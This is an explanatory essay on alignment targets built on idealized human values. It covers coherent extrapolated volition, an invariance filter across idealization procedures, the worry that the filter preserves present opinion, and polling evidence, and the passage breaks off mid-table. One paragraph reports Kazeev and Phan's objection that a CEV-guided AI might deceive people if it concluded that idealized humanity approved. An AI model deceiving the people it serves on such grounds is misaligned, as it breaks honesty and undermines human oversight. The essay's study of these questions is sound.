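# Agreement among idealized values and present majority opinion

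## Acting only on values that survive every way of idealizing

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to do what people want, or what would be good for them. What people want from a system that drafts letters is usually clear, but for a system powerful enough to reshape a society, someone has to decide which wants should guide it. People can ask for things because of false beliefs, anger, habit or too little thought, so several proposals would have the AI follow what people would want if they were better informed, more consistent or more reflective. Philosophers call this imagined improvement idealization.

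Different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different conclusions about values. One cautious rule has the AI act only on conclusions that every way of idealizing supports. Critics object that this rule would make today's moral opinions permanent. Much of the dispute arises because "agreement" can mean agreement among improved judgments or agreement among people as they are now.

### Why anyone would idealize

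Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the best-known example. Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of two boxes, A and B, holds one. Fred guesses A and asks a friend to hand him that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in B.

Giving Fred box A would follow his request, but it seems a poor way to help him. Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened A. He would later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because he guessed wrongly. And he would have asked for B if he had known one simple fact. Yudkowsky calls the request for A Fred's decision and the wish for B his volition.

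Fred lacks only one fact here, the location of the diamond, and he would thank anyone who supplied it. In Yudkowsky's next case, Fred wants to kill a man named Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but he actually hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Reaching that verdict takes more than supplying one fact, because we have to correct Fred's beliefs about himself and take seriously his wish to be a different sort of person.

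A larger motive is that whole societies make moral mistakes. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks which practices that are normal now will look as bad to later generations. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article from an online reference work on AI alignment, raises the same worry using the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it might have spent the future arranging glorious deaths in battle. If locking in those values would have been wrong, it is hard to see why anyone alive today should lock in their own.

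Idealizing also has a danger. People are bad at guessing what others would think after reflection, and too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky holds that once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other humans should treat the matter as settled. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine that could model Fred's mind in detail.

### The basic terms

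An idealization procedure improves a person's attitudes in a specified way, such as by adding information, argument or consistency. It starts from the values and beliefs the person actually has, called the starting attitudes, and yields an idealized verdict, which is what the improved person would judge about a given question. In the two-box case, the procedure is to add the fact about where the diamond is, the starting attitudes are Fred's wish for a diamond and his false belief about box A, and the idealized verdict is "box B". One person can have several idealized verdicts on a single question, one for each procedure. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose attitudes go into the procedure, which might be one person, one country or all of humanity.

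Most procedures in the literature combine a few ingredients. To see how they differ, suppose that Mara sees nothing wrong with keeping chimpanzees in cages for medical research.

- Full information. Mara learns every relevant fact, for instance how chimpanzees experience confinement and what the research has achieved.
- Vivid acquaintance. She may know the facts on paper already. Now she spends months beside the cages, and months on the hospital ward whose patients are waiting for the research.
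- Long argument. She hears every serious argument for and against, with as much time as she needs to answer each.
- Removal of bias. Her salary comes from the laboratory and she likes to please her colleagues. The procedure asks what she would think without these influences.
- Coherence. She condemns solitary confinement for human prisoners because of the suffering it causes. She has to bring this principle and her opinion of the cages into line.
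- Growing up together. Mara does not reflect alone. She and other people mature over many years in each other's company, arguing and changing one another's minds.

These ingredients can be combined. Arbital lists three main directions for idealizing an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", meaning self-knowledge and some degree of self-control. The article adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others.

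A blow to the head or a skilled propagandist can change a person's mind without improving it. Calling a process an idealization procedure doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky jokes that he could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads a message in its waving leaves. Any proposal of this kind therefore needs a set of admissible procedures, the ones whose results count. People also disagree about who should be on the committee that chooses this set and what test they should use.

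### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal in this family is the one that gave Yudkowsky's essay its title. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would wish for if people had more knowledge and quicker minds, if they came closer to being the people they would like to be, and if they had matured further in each other's company. The AI is to work out these wishes from detailed models of human minds and to act where they cohere. (Coherence in the essay depends on how strong and how settled people's wishes are, so it is not a simple majority vote.)

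LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of people's idealized wishes and should otherwise keep acceptable options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however idealized, would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. Idealized people might still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them.

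Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete before he published it. In a passage he left in the final version, he explained that he had confused two tasks while writing it. One was to describe a lasting order that people might enjoy living under. The other was to describe an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity would like to put in its place. He now wanted CEV only for the second task, but some of the essay's rules suited the first. He was correcting the design, and he kept the idea of idealizing. The Arbital article still presents CEV as the ideal goal for an extremely advanced AI that its makers know how to align on complicated targets. It also warns against trying this with a first system, for which it recommends a limited AI for particular tasks.

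Opinion in 2026 is more reserved. The LessWrong page, revised in April of that year, lists two main problems: CEV would be very hard to implement, and human values may not converge. In *Position*, a workshop paper against training AI on aggregated human preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree with Yudkowsky that an idealized target should replace the preferences people reveal in the moment. But they object that CEV still defines the right answer as whatever humanity would want, so nobody can use it before solving the entire problem of extrapolation. They also think it would permit too much, since an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approves of some well-meant deception. They prefer a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which people can check today, with room for differing values above it.

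In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively help people flourish, but they fear that hidden assumptions about the good life would make this help paternalistic. They would therefore leave the choice of goals to individual users and communities. A person may authorize a system to hold her to her own higher aims, but nobody else should set those aims for her. This keeps a little of the original idea, since a person's considered goals can still take priority over her impulses, but it gives up on a single verdict for everybody.

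CEV is a reference point more than a plan anyone is about to carry out. The question it raised remains open for anyone who thinks improved values should guide a powerful machine.

### Different procedures, different answers

The two-box case makes idealization look easier than it is, because all four descriptions of Fred's mistake favour the same box. Suppose instead that box A holds a glass copy of a diamond, so good that Fred will never notice. If he gets A, he won't be disappointed or regret it, so the first two descriptions no longer give any reason to prefer B. The last two still do, because he wanted a diamond and would have asked for B with full knowledge. A procedure that predicts Fred's later satisfaction now gives a different result from one that informs him beforehand.

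Idealizing Mara's values could lead to different results in more ways. Coherence requires her principle about suffering to fit with her opinion of the cages, but she could make them consistent either by condemning the cages or by deciding that suffering matters less than she thought. The effect of vivid acquaintance may depend on the order of events. She could end up defending the research if she sees the ward first and opposing it if she sees the cages first, even if she eventually sees everything. Removing her biases requires deciding whether her pity for the animals or her earlier detachment was the distortion. Full information doesn't obviously help either, since she might know everything about chimpanzees and patients and still have to decide how much each should count.

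Anyone who doubts the verdict about the boxes can open them and check. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral questions also have independent answers to check against. Many who favour idealization think they do not, and that a person's idealized attitudes are what make something valuable for that person. On this view, one cannot rank the procedures by how often they get the right answer, because there is no right answer apart from the procedures.

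Yudkowsky expected that different possible futures of the same Fred, each educated for years, would write different programs for an AI. He called this kind of unpredictability in an extrapolated wish "spread". He also granted that the programmers' choice of a first procedure could have a huge effect on the future. Several satisfactory starting points might lead to essentially the same end, or each might lead to a different one. An AI could look for a possibility that stands out as best. If none did, he was willing to accept any of them as long as the result was a good place to live.

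Others will find that hard to accept. If two procedures lead to different futures and nobody can say why one is better, then whoever picks the procedure has in effect picked the future. That is close to a few programmers imposing their own values on everyone else, which idealization was supposed to prevent.

One appealing remedy is to consider every admissible procedure and act only on the conclusions they share. A conclusion has invariance across procedures when every admissible procedure gives the same verdict. Suppose Mara would oppose torturing chimpanzees for amusement after full information, after long argument, after the removal of her biases, and after any other admissible procedure. Then nobody needs to settle which procedure is the true idealization before acting on her verdict. Nor does it matter whether somebody rigged the choice among them, since any choice would give the same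 verdict. For the same reason, people trust a measurement more when several different instruments agree on it.

Applied to a whole population, this gives the invariance filter, which permits acting on a value conclusion only if enough people would accept it under every admissible procedure. The filter is stricter than CEV, in which the AI looks for coherence among people it has extrapolated by a single complicated procedure, though that procedure can be revised later.

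This test is demanding. Suppose there are three admissible procedures, and a conclusion passes only if at least 90 per cent of people would accept it under each of them. A conclusion that 97, 95 and 93 per cent would accept passes, but one that 99, 98 and 55 per cent would accept fails, even though nearly everyone would accept it under two of the procedures. Because a conclusion must pass under every procedure, adding another procedure can shorten the list of approved conclusions but never lengthen it.

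The default is what happens on a question where the filter approves nothing. The designers choose it in advance. For example, the AI might stay out of the matter, or existing law might continue.

### The objection that the rule is conservative

Many moral views that now seem obvious began with few supporters. One objection to requiring agreement is that it will block such views. Present majority opinion is what more than half of actual people accept at a given time, before any idealization, and a reformer is by definition someone who departs from it. If the AI may act only on what enough people accept, it won't act on the reformer's view, and the default, which in practice is often the existing arrangement, will continue.

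Historical examples support the objection. Kazeev and Phan point out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms that failed by the majorities' own moral standards. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A critic would say that if the Americans of 1800 had owned a powerful machine that acted only on broad agreement, it might have preserved their prejudices for as long as it ran.

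Yudkowsky had a related worry about his own proposal, though he was thinking more of changes to the procedure itself than of public opinion. One reason he declared the essay obsolete was that its rules about agreement put too much inertia into the system, so that people would find it too hard to agree on any large step beyond what the programmers had first built.

The critic can add that the burden of persuasion is uneven. Someone who wants the chimpanzees out of their cages has to win over most of humanity before the machine will help them, while people who are content with the cages don't have to persuade anyone if the cages are the default.

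## Three kinds of agreement and how they differ

The reformer who opposes the cages has to persuade most of humanity only if the machine uses people's present opinions. The invariance filter uses the opinions they would hold after various improvements. Suppose a woman defends the cages now but would condemn them after hearing the arguments. Under the procedure of argument, she counts as agreeing with the reformer even before the reformer has persuaded her.

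A view can therefore be unpopular among actual people and popular among improved ones. Each person can also be settled, reaching their own verdict by every route, while the group remains split. Some notation helps distinguish these cases.

### Definitions

Let v(p, i, q) be the idealized verdict of person p on question q after procedure i. For simplicity, the verdict is 1 if the person accepts the conclusion and 0 if she rejects it or can't decide. Let v(p, now, q) be her present verdict. There are n people in the extrapolation base, and the designers have already chosen the admissible procedures.

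1. Invariance across procedures, for one person. Person p is invariant on question q if v(p, i, q) has the same value for every admissible procedure i. Other people's opinions don't matter here. Mara is invariant about torturing chimpanzees for amusement, but not about the cages if information leaves her in favour of them and argument turns her against them.
2. Agreement among people after idealization. Take a single procedure i, apply it to everyone, and count the people who accept the conclusion. Call this number N(i, q). It is the sum of v(p, i, q) over all n people. They agree under procedure i if N(i, q) is at least k, where k is a threshold that the designers set.
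3. Agreement among people now. Count the people who accept the conclusion today, and call this number N(now, q). They agree now if it reaches the threshold, and the conclusion is present majority opinion if it is more than half of n.

Invariance compares one person with herself. Both kinds of agreement compare different people with each other.

The invariance filter requires at least k of the n people to accept q under every admissible procedure. In symbols, N(i, q) ≥ k for every admissible i. The rule doesn't include the present count, N(now, q), unless the designers admit a procedure that leaves people exactly as they are.

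### Five farmers and a river

Suppose that five people farm a valley with one river, so n is 5, and that a conclusion needs four of them, so k is 4. The admissible procedures are information, argument and the removal of self-interest. Four of the farms lie upstream and one lies at the bottom of the valley. One of the farmers is the heiress of the family that first settled there. Consider five conclusions:

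- A: Nobody should poison the river.
- B: The upstream farms may take all the water they want before anyone else gets any.
- C: The seasonal workers should have a vote in the valley's affairs.
- D: The founding family should own the river.
- E: It is wrong to kill animals for food.

The numbers below are invented. Each is the number of farmers who accept the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Now | After information | After argument | Without self-interest | Passes the filter? |
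|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | no |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | no |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no |

Conclusion A is popular and passes. Four of the five farmers accept it, and the fifth rejects it because he thinks his sheep dip does no harm downstream. He would accept A either if he knew the facts or if he had no financial interest in cheap dip. Conclusion B is equally popular, because it suits the four upstream farmers, but it fails. Those farmers already know the facts about the river, so more information would not change their minds. However, only one of the five would still accept B after hearing the arguments, and only two would accept it if their own income were not at stake.

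Conclusions C and D are unpopular now. Only one farmer wants the workers to vote, mostly because the others have never thought about it. After any of the three procedures, at least four farmers would want this, so C passes. Only the heiress thinks her family should own the river. If the others learned that her great-grandfather dug the channels and paid for the dam, three of them would agree with her. But they would change their minds again after hearing the arguments against letting one family control everyone's water, so D fails.

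A and B start with four supporters each, and C and D with one each, but the results differ within each pair. Present support is therefore neither enough to pass nor necessary for passing. B and D have the same result because their counts after idealization are identical, even though four people accept B today and only one accepts D. Changing any number in the "now" column would not change the last column.

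This logical point doesn't establish how often real views behave like B or C. Every procedure starts from the attitudes people actually have, so popular views may well usually do better than unpopular ones. We need experiments and surveys to find out how far opinion moves in practice.

The table also doesn't show which farmers accept C. Four accept it after information and four accept it without self-interest, but a different farmer may hold out each time. If so, only three of the five accept C under every procedure. C still passes, because the filter requires at least four acceptors under each procedure but doesn't require them to be the same four. A stricter rule would require at least four people who each accept C under every procedure. The two rules are easy to confuse because "enough people accept it under every procedure" could mean either.

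One reason to prefer the looser version is that at least four of the five farmers would accept C under whichever procedure turns out to be the true idealization, which is enough for the argument for the filter. The stricter version would also guarantee that a fixed group of people has robust opinions, but it's not obvious why the same people should have to accept C under every procedure.

The same three farmers accept Conclusion E now and after every procedure, and the other two never do. Each farmer's answer is invariant, but the group still disagrees. The table covers every procedure the valley has, so none of them will bring the five to agreement.

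E also has a majority today and after every procedure, but it still fails the filter, which requires four farmers out of five. It would pass with a threshold of three, a bare majority. The filter is cautious here, but the caution comes from that threshold and not from any reliance on present opinion. On a question like E the AI falls back on the default, and people who dislike the default will be annoyed to hear that they were in the majority.

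### The price of acting on an unpopular conclusion

Reformers may welcome C, but the four farmers who don't want the workers to vote may see it as a machine overruling them for their own good. Yudkowsky saw this danger in ordinary politics, where he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting.

He also proposed a measure, called distance, of how far an idealized verdict lies from the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained the matter. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, today's Fred could not make sense of the verdict at all. If C lies at a short distance, the problem is small, because the AI could explain the case for the workers and the farmers would soon agree in fact as well as in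 theory. The hard cases are those in which no conversation of reasonable length would persuade people.

Arbital returns to the ancient Greeks for a case of this kind. Suppose they built a machine to work out their extrapolated volition and looked at the result before switching it on. If they saw a future without glorious deaths in battle, they would be horrified and tempted to overrule the machine, which would defeat the purpose of building it. But refusing to look is also dangerous, because they could miss a technical mistake that ends with the world turned into paperclips.

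One possible compromise in the article is to let a single person look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", with the programmers learning nothing else after a "stop". This limits the damage a tempted programmer can do. But it does not solve the Greeks' problem if that person is an ordinary Greek who judges by the opinions he already has. A check meant to catch errors could then block the conclusions that the present population finds shocking.

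### From "all the idealized verdicts agree" to "most people agree"

Even if enough people would accept q under every admissible procedure, it doesn't follow that most people accept q today. In the example of the farmers, enough people would accept conclusion C under every admissible procedure, but only one person in five accepts it today.

A critic of the filter could make the same inference in reverse, objecting that if most people reject a reform, the idealized verdicts can't all support it, so the AI will never carry it out. This is no more valid than the forward version, since most of the valley rejects reform C and the filter approves it. For the objection to work, the critic would have to show something more, for instance that the procedures hardly change anyone's views.

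Ordinary vocabulary makes it tempting to infer present agreement from agreement among idealized verdicts. A consensus normally exists among actual people, and one finds out about it by asking them, but a "consensus among idealized verdicts" can exist even if nobody yet holds the opinion in question. "Robust" is similarly ambiguous. Robust support for a policy usually means that many people back it and won't easily change their minds. A conclusion is robust across procedures if it stays the same when the method of idealizing changes, even if almost nobody supports it at present.

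The word "we" may cause the most confusion between idealized values and present opinion. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and its meaning depends on the "if", which is the first thing lost in a summary. "What we would want if we knew more" becomes "what we would want", then "what we want", which describes present public opinion.

Arbital puts an asterisk after verbs that describe idealized attitudes. "Want" refers to what people want today and "want*" to what they would want after extrapolation, so people may agree* on a matter they currently disagree about. The notation is ugly, but it makes it easier to notice when someone confuses present attitudes with idealized ones. For example, "Most people reject this reform, so most people would reject* it" plainly needs another premise.

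The standard examples probably add to the confusion. Nearly everyone would object* to an AI that turned them into paperclips, and nearly everyone also objects to it now. Someone who learns the idea from this example could easily conclude that the AI acts on things everyone already agrees about. Someone who saw only conclusion A, and never C, could misunderstand the filter in the same way.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong comes close to the mistake. One participant, gRR, in *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, favoured an AI that would remove threats to humanity's survival and do nothing else until everybody's extrapolated volition agreed on it. Another participant objected that if most of humanity wanted to kill a minority, "obviously there won't be a consensus to stop the killing", so the AI would not interfere. This objection infers what the extrapolated people could agree on from what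 a majority wants. gRR replied that the majority might want the killing only because of false beliefs or insufficient intelligence, in which case their extrapolated volitions would not endorse it and the AI would step in.

The critic's comment also took up the phrase "a strong human consensus" and pointed out that most people alive believe in the supernatural and would not consent to having that belief corrected. gRR replied to this point with "Strong consensus of their CEV-s". The same comment by the critic had also asked whether people's extrapolated volitions would want the correction. The critic had both questions in mind but did not clearly separate them, so it would be unfair to call the comment a textbook example of the fallacy.

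After the correction, the critic restated the case entirely in idealized terms. Suppose that 80 per cent of people, once extrapolated, would want to kill the other 20 per cent and take their resources, and that the 20 per cent would object. Even their idealized verdicts would not produce a consensus to stop the killing, so gRR's AI would not intervene. gRR doubted that extrapolated people would want to kill for resources when there was plenty for everyone. But gRR had also accepted that the AI would not intervene if people were so fundamentally different, and could see no moral grounds on which it should. Distinguishing present from idealized agreement therefore answered one objection but left a better one, because an AI that does nothing by default without a consensus also does nothing to protect the victims.

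### Peirce and the opinion at the end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew a similar distinction for factual beliefs in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He identified truth with the opinion that everyone who investigates would eventually reach, as distinct from the opinion people hold at any particular time. He thought human stubbornness might delay this agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts. Even then, in his view, that claim would not be the opinion that enough investigation would have produced.

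So a belief can be universal and still fail Peirce's test, much as conclusion B can be popular and fail the filter. But the tests differ in two ways. Peirce expected investigators to converge because they are all studying the same real things, which do not depend on what anyone in particular thinks. There may be nothing similar to make people's values converge, and then the farmers' lasting disagreement over killing animals could be the final state of the inquiry. Peirce also had one method in mind, scientific investigation, whereas the filter involves several procedures, with nobody to say which is right.

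Arbital makes a related point about what people can agree on today, using the example of two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, and neither would be happy with a compromise halfway between the exponents. But they could agree to build an AI that weighs evidence properly and let it work out the answer.

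This is present agreement on a method, and it leaves the answer open. A supporter of CEV can likewise seek present support for a procedure without needing present support for what it later recommends. The five farmers might all agree today to "whatever we would think after hearing the arguments", although four of them would be dismayed to learn that this includes votes for the workers. Arbital acknowledges that such agreements are easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

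### Weighing wishes instead of counting people

The filter counts how many people agree, while CEV also weighs how strong and settled their wishes are. CEV's supporters often point this out in reply to worries about majority rule. Yudkowsky writes that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote", and he gives less weight to wishes that contradict themselves, which he calls muddle. For example, someone might not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

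In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a minor, muddled, opposing preference held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if, for instance, each minor, muddled preference had a weight of 1 and each strong, unmuddled one a weight of 7, the totals for a hundred people would be 60 against 70.

Coherence in his sense rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create, and he wanted to require less consensus to prevent a narrow range of bad futures than to steer humanity into a narrow range of good ones.

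In his example, it is 80 per cent likely that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Reasons to promote what our future selves will value weaken with distance much faster than reasons not to destroy it.

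Yudkowsky soon moved these rules out of the AI's first procedure because of the inertia they might cause. He now thought that a strong enough win should perhaps be sufficient to rewrite the procedure entirely, without political compromise. He still liked compromise over ordinary rules, but he worried about compromise over the rules for making rules, because people who have to compromise on whether to abolish compromise will hardly ever abolish it.

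CEV departs from present opinion by extrapolating people's wishes before combining them. Yudkowsky's remark that CEV is not a majority vote concerns only how the extrapolated wishes are combined, so it does not answer the charge that CEV conserves present opinion. Applying the same weights to the wishes people have today would not produce a majority vote either, but the result would be just as closely tied to current attitudes. The weighting is a further departure, and it protects a different group of people, minorities who care a great deal.

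Arbital's article uses animals as an example. It proposes to extrapolate only living humans, so animals have no say. It nevertheless holds that a vegan should not need to seize control of the procedure to keep animals safe. With a superintelligence to provide for them, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. The group may have to give up influence over other questions in return, which the article considers fair when others do not share the group's concern.

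The parliamentary model comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised it for people unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has limited influence in an imaginary parliament, and more of it can go to the questions that matter most under that theory. Bargaining among people's extrapolated volitions in CEV could work in roughly the same way.

The filter does not help the vegans in this way. If k is 80 per cent and 90 per cent of people would accept some use of animals under every procedure, that use passes, however strongly the other 10 per cent object. A threshold above 90 per cent would let the vegans stop the AI from acting on that conclusion, but not make it protect the animals, because protection would also need a supermajority. The outcome would then depend on the default.

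But giving weight to strong feelings has its own danger. Under the original rules of Bostrom's parliament, if the members could not reach a deal, each would have some chance of becoming dictator. A 2023 Arbital note accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of the population are "trolls" who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose also that the hell they would create is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, so that heaven is worth 1 and hell −100.

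Without a deal, an ordinary member can expect at best a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell, which is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. A deal in which the trolls take all the resources but hurt no one is worth 0, which is slightly better. So 1 per cent of the population could get all the resources by having sufficiently horrible wishes. The note concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictator. Under the filter, the trolls couldn't do this, because 1 per cent of the population can never get anything approved by itself.

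### When nearly everyone would endorse something terrible

The definitions don't guarantee that idealized agreement is present agreement with the mistakes removed, though the examples so far may have suggested it. Arbital discusses what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem from the point of view of the few people who sponsor an AI project and have agreed to give everyone's extrapolated values equal weight.

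In Arbital's scenario, the sponsors might worry that 90 per cent of humanity would, after extrapolation, cheerfully choose a world in which they themselves have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The sponsors belong to the 10 per cent who are appalled by this and would remain appalled after any amount of reflection. Arbital stipulates that any reasonable extrapolation process would lead the 90 per cent to the same choice, so the result is not due to a faulty process. Counting strength of preference would not help the minority either, because the others would enjoy being god-emperors enough to outweigh even a strong objection.

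The case passes every test in the definitions. If all admissible procedures are reasonable, each of the 90 per cent is invariant. They agree with one another under every procedure, and the conclusion passes the filter at a threshold of 80 per cent. It would also pass under CEV's weighting.

This doesn't depend on what these people think today. They might sincerely condemn slavery now and turn out to be selfish only "at the core", as Arbital puts it. Present majority opinion would then be better than the idealized verdicts, and an AI that preserved it would do less harm than one that followed those verdicts. The usual worry about conservatism rests on the assumption that idealization moves people towards better views. This is probably true of most procedures anyone would want to admit, but it's an assumption about human beings that the filter can't establish.

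A philosopher who believes in independent moral facts can call the outcome terrible even if nearly everyone would endorse it after reflection, because the 90 per cent could be wrong about those facts. Arbital instead holds that when a person calls something right, the standard is her own extrapolated volition. On this account, the sponsors can truthfully call the outcome wrong because it conflicts with their own extrapolated volitions, and agreement among others doesn't change what the sponsors mean by "wrong".

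Raising the threshold helps a little. At 95 per cent, the AI would not treat permission to hurt artificial people as approved. But a ban on hurting them would not reach 95 per cent either, so the default would apply. If the default is that the AI leaves people alone, they can still create artificial people and hurt them without its help.

Arbital suggests a sequence of checks. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition. It then extrapolates the volition of only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, to determine whether they would accept the first result. These extrapolated contributors can accept or reject the result but cannot correct it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition again, leaving out the parts of people that would act on their own without concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors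 reject this second result too, the AI shuts down safely and its makers reconsider.

The step that removes the selfish parts has some poetic justice. Anyone who calls it unfair to exclude the version of her that would trample on others has to explain why that version deserves consideration it would never give them. Arbital also insists that fairness doesn't oblige the sponsors to run something they would regret building.

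The scheme would stop the disaster if the sponsors' idealized values are better than everyone else's. The example stipulates that they are, but nothing guarantees it outside the example. Selfish sponsors could use the same veto to block a decent result, and keep blocking until the AI shut down. The contributors' extrapolated selves hold the veto, so the contributors' present opinions have no formal role. Even so, paying for or building the machine gives a small group a power that the other people in the extrapolation base lack.

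## Evidence that opinion today and opinion after reflection differ

The numbers behind the farmers' changes of mind are invented, and the evidence about real people is indirect. Nobody has observed a fully idealized verdict, because nobody knows every relevant fact, has heard every argument, or has had centuries to mature. Researchers can observe only substitutes, such as a country's opinion sixty years later or voters' opinions after a weekend of debate.

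### Sixty years of opinion on interracial marriage

In 1958 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between white and black people. Four per cent did, and 94 per cent did not. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval at the level that disapproval had reached 63 years earlier. Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, lists the readings up to that year, including these:

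| Year | Approve (%) | Disapprove (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4 | 94 | 3 |
| 1968 | 20 | 73 | 8 |
| 1978 | 36 | 54 | 10 |
| 1983 | 43 | 50 | 7 |
| 1991 | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| 1997 | 64 | 27 | 9 |
| 2007 | 77 | 17 | 6 |

Disapproval was below half by 1991, but approval didn't pass half until 1997, so for several years neither view had a majority. Gallup changed the wording of its question as the accepted words for black people changed, and Carroll's text and table give different wordings for 1958. Still, changes in wording could hardly account for a 90-point change.

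Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 recoiling from these marriages, and they would have had plenty of company in 1958. The national figure hides a disagreement, though. In 1968, 56 per cent of black respondents approved, against 17 per cent of white ones. (Gallup has no separate figure for black respondents in 1958.)

### Why later opinion is not better-reflected opinion

Most of the adults of 1958 had died by 2021, so the series does not show what the public of 1958 would have thought after reflection.

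A majority can reverse without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a town has 60 old people, of whom 10 per cent accept some practice, and 40 young people, of whom 90 per cent do. That makes 42 supporters out of 100. If 30 of the old people die and are replaced by 30 newcomers who accept the practice at the same rate as the young, the number of supporters rises to 66.

Many people changed their minds about interracial marriage, and the replacement of older generations by younger ones explains only part of the rise in approval. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, which reports a 2011 poll, compares approval in 1991 and 2011 among people born in the same years. Approval rose by at least 30 percentage points in every such group. Gallup concludes that changing attitudes probably mattered more than generational replacement, though both contributed.

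Americans who came to approve of interracial marriage may have done so without much reflection. The Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 1967, when few Americans approved of it, and some may have come to approve later because they got used to it. Norms also spread by conformity. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on a classic model in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her neighbours' opinions. If the network links people closely enough, everyone ends up agreeing. For example, if three people rate a practice 0, 3 and 9 out of 10, and each adopts the average of all three, they will all rate it 4 the next day without having heard any argument about it.

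Material conditions may also affect people's values. Tomašev and colleagues cite research according to which scarcity makes people prioritize conformity and security, while stability makes them value autonomy and self-expression. If so, a country could become more tolerant because it became richer.

Public opinion sometimes gets worse over time, whichever side of an issue one takes. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, then slipped to 65 per cent by May 2026. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support went from 55 to 37 per cent, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 per cent. Supporters of same-sex marriage will think that opinion has got worse since 2022, and opponents will think that it got worse over the 26 years before that.

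The marriage series is good evidence that a view can change even when nearly everyone holds it. It is weak evidence about what Americans in 1958 would have concluded with better information and arguments, because nobody gave a sample of them that information and those arguments and then measured their opinions.

### A weekend of argument in Dallas

A deliberative poll offers a rough comparison of opinion before and after reflection. The organizers question a random sample of the public, let its members study and discuss the issues, and then question them again. America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three completed it. According to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), the research organization NORC recruited these voters from a nationally representative panel.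 It also recruited a control group of 844, who answered essentially the same questionnaires over the same period but received no briefing and joined no organized discussion.

The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. The ratings were confidential and no group had to reach a joint decision, which reduced the pressure to conform.

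As an idealization procedure, the event combined some information and some argument with very little growing up together. *America in One Room*, a summary by Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, which helped to organize the event, reports that participants' average score on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, still far from full information, while the control group gained one point.

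The summary gives the whole sample's support, before and after, for 22 of the 47 proposals. Nine of them were:

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54 | 39 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47 | 74 |
| Admit more skilled workers | 49 | 57 |
| Admit more low-skilled workers where industries need them | 60 | 80 |
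| Continue protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 65 | 79 |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | 48 | 40 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 43 | 13 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before they can apply to stay | 45 | 25 |
| Secure access to health insurance despite existing illness | 90 | 97 |

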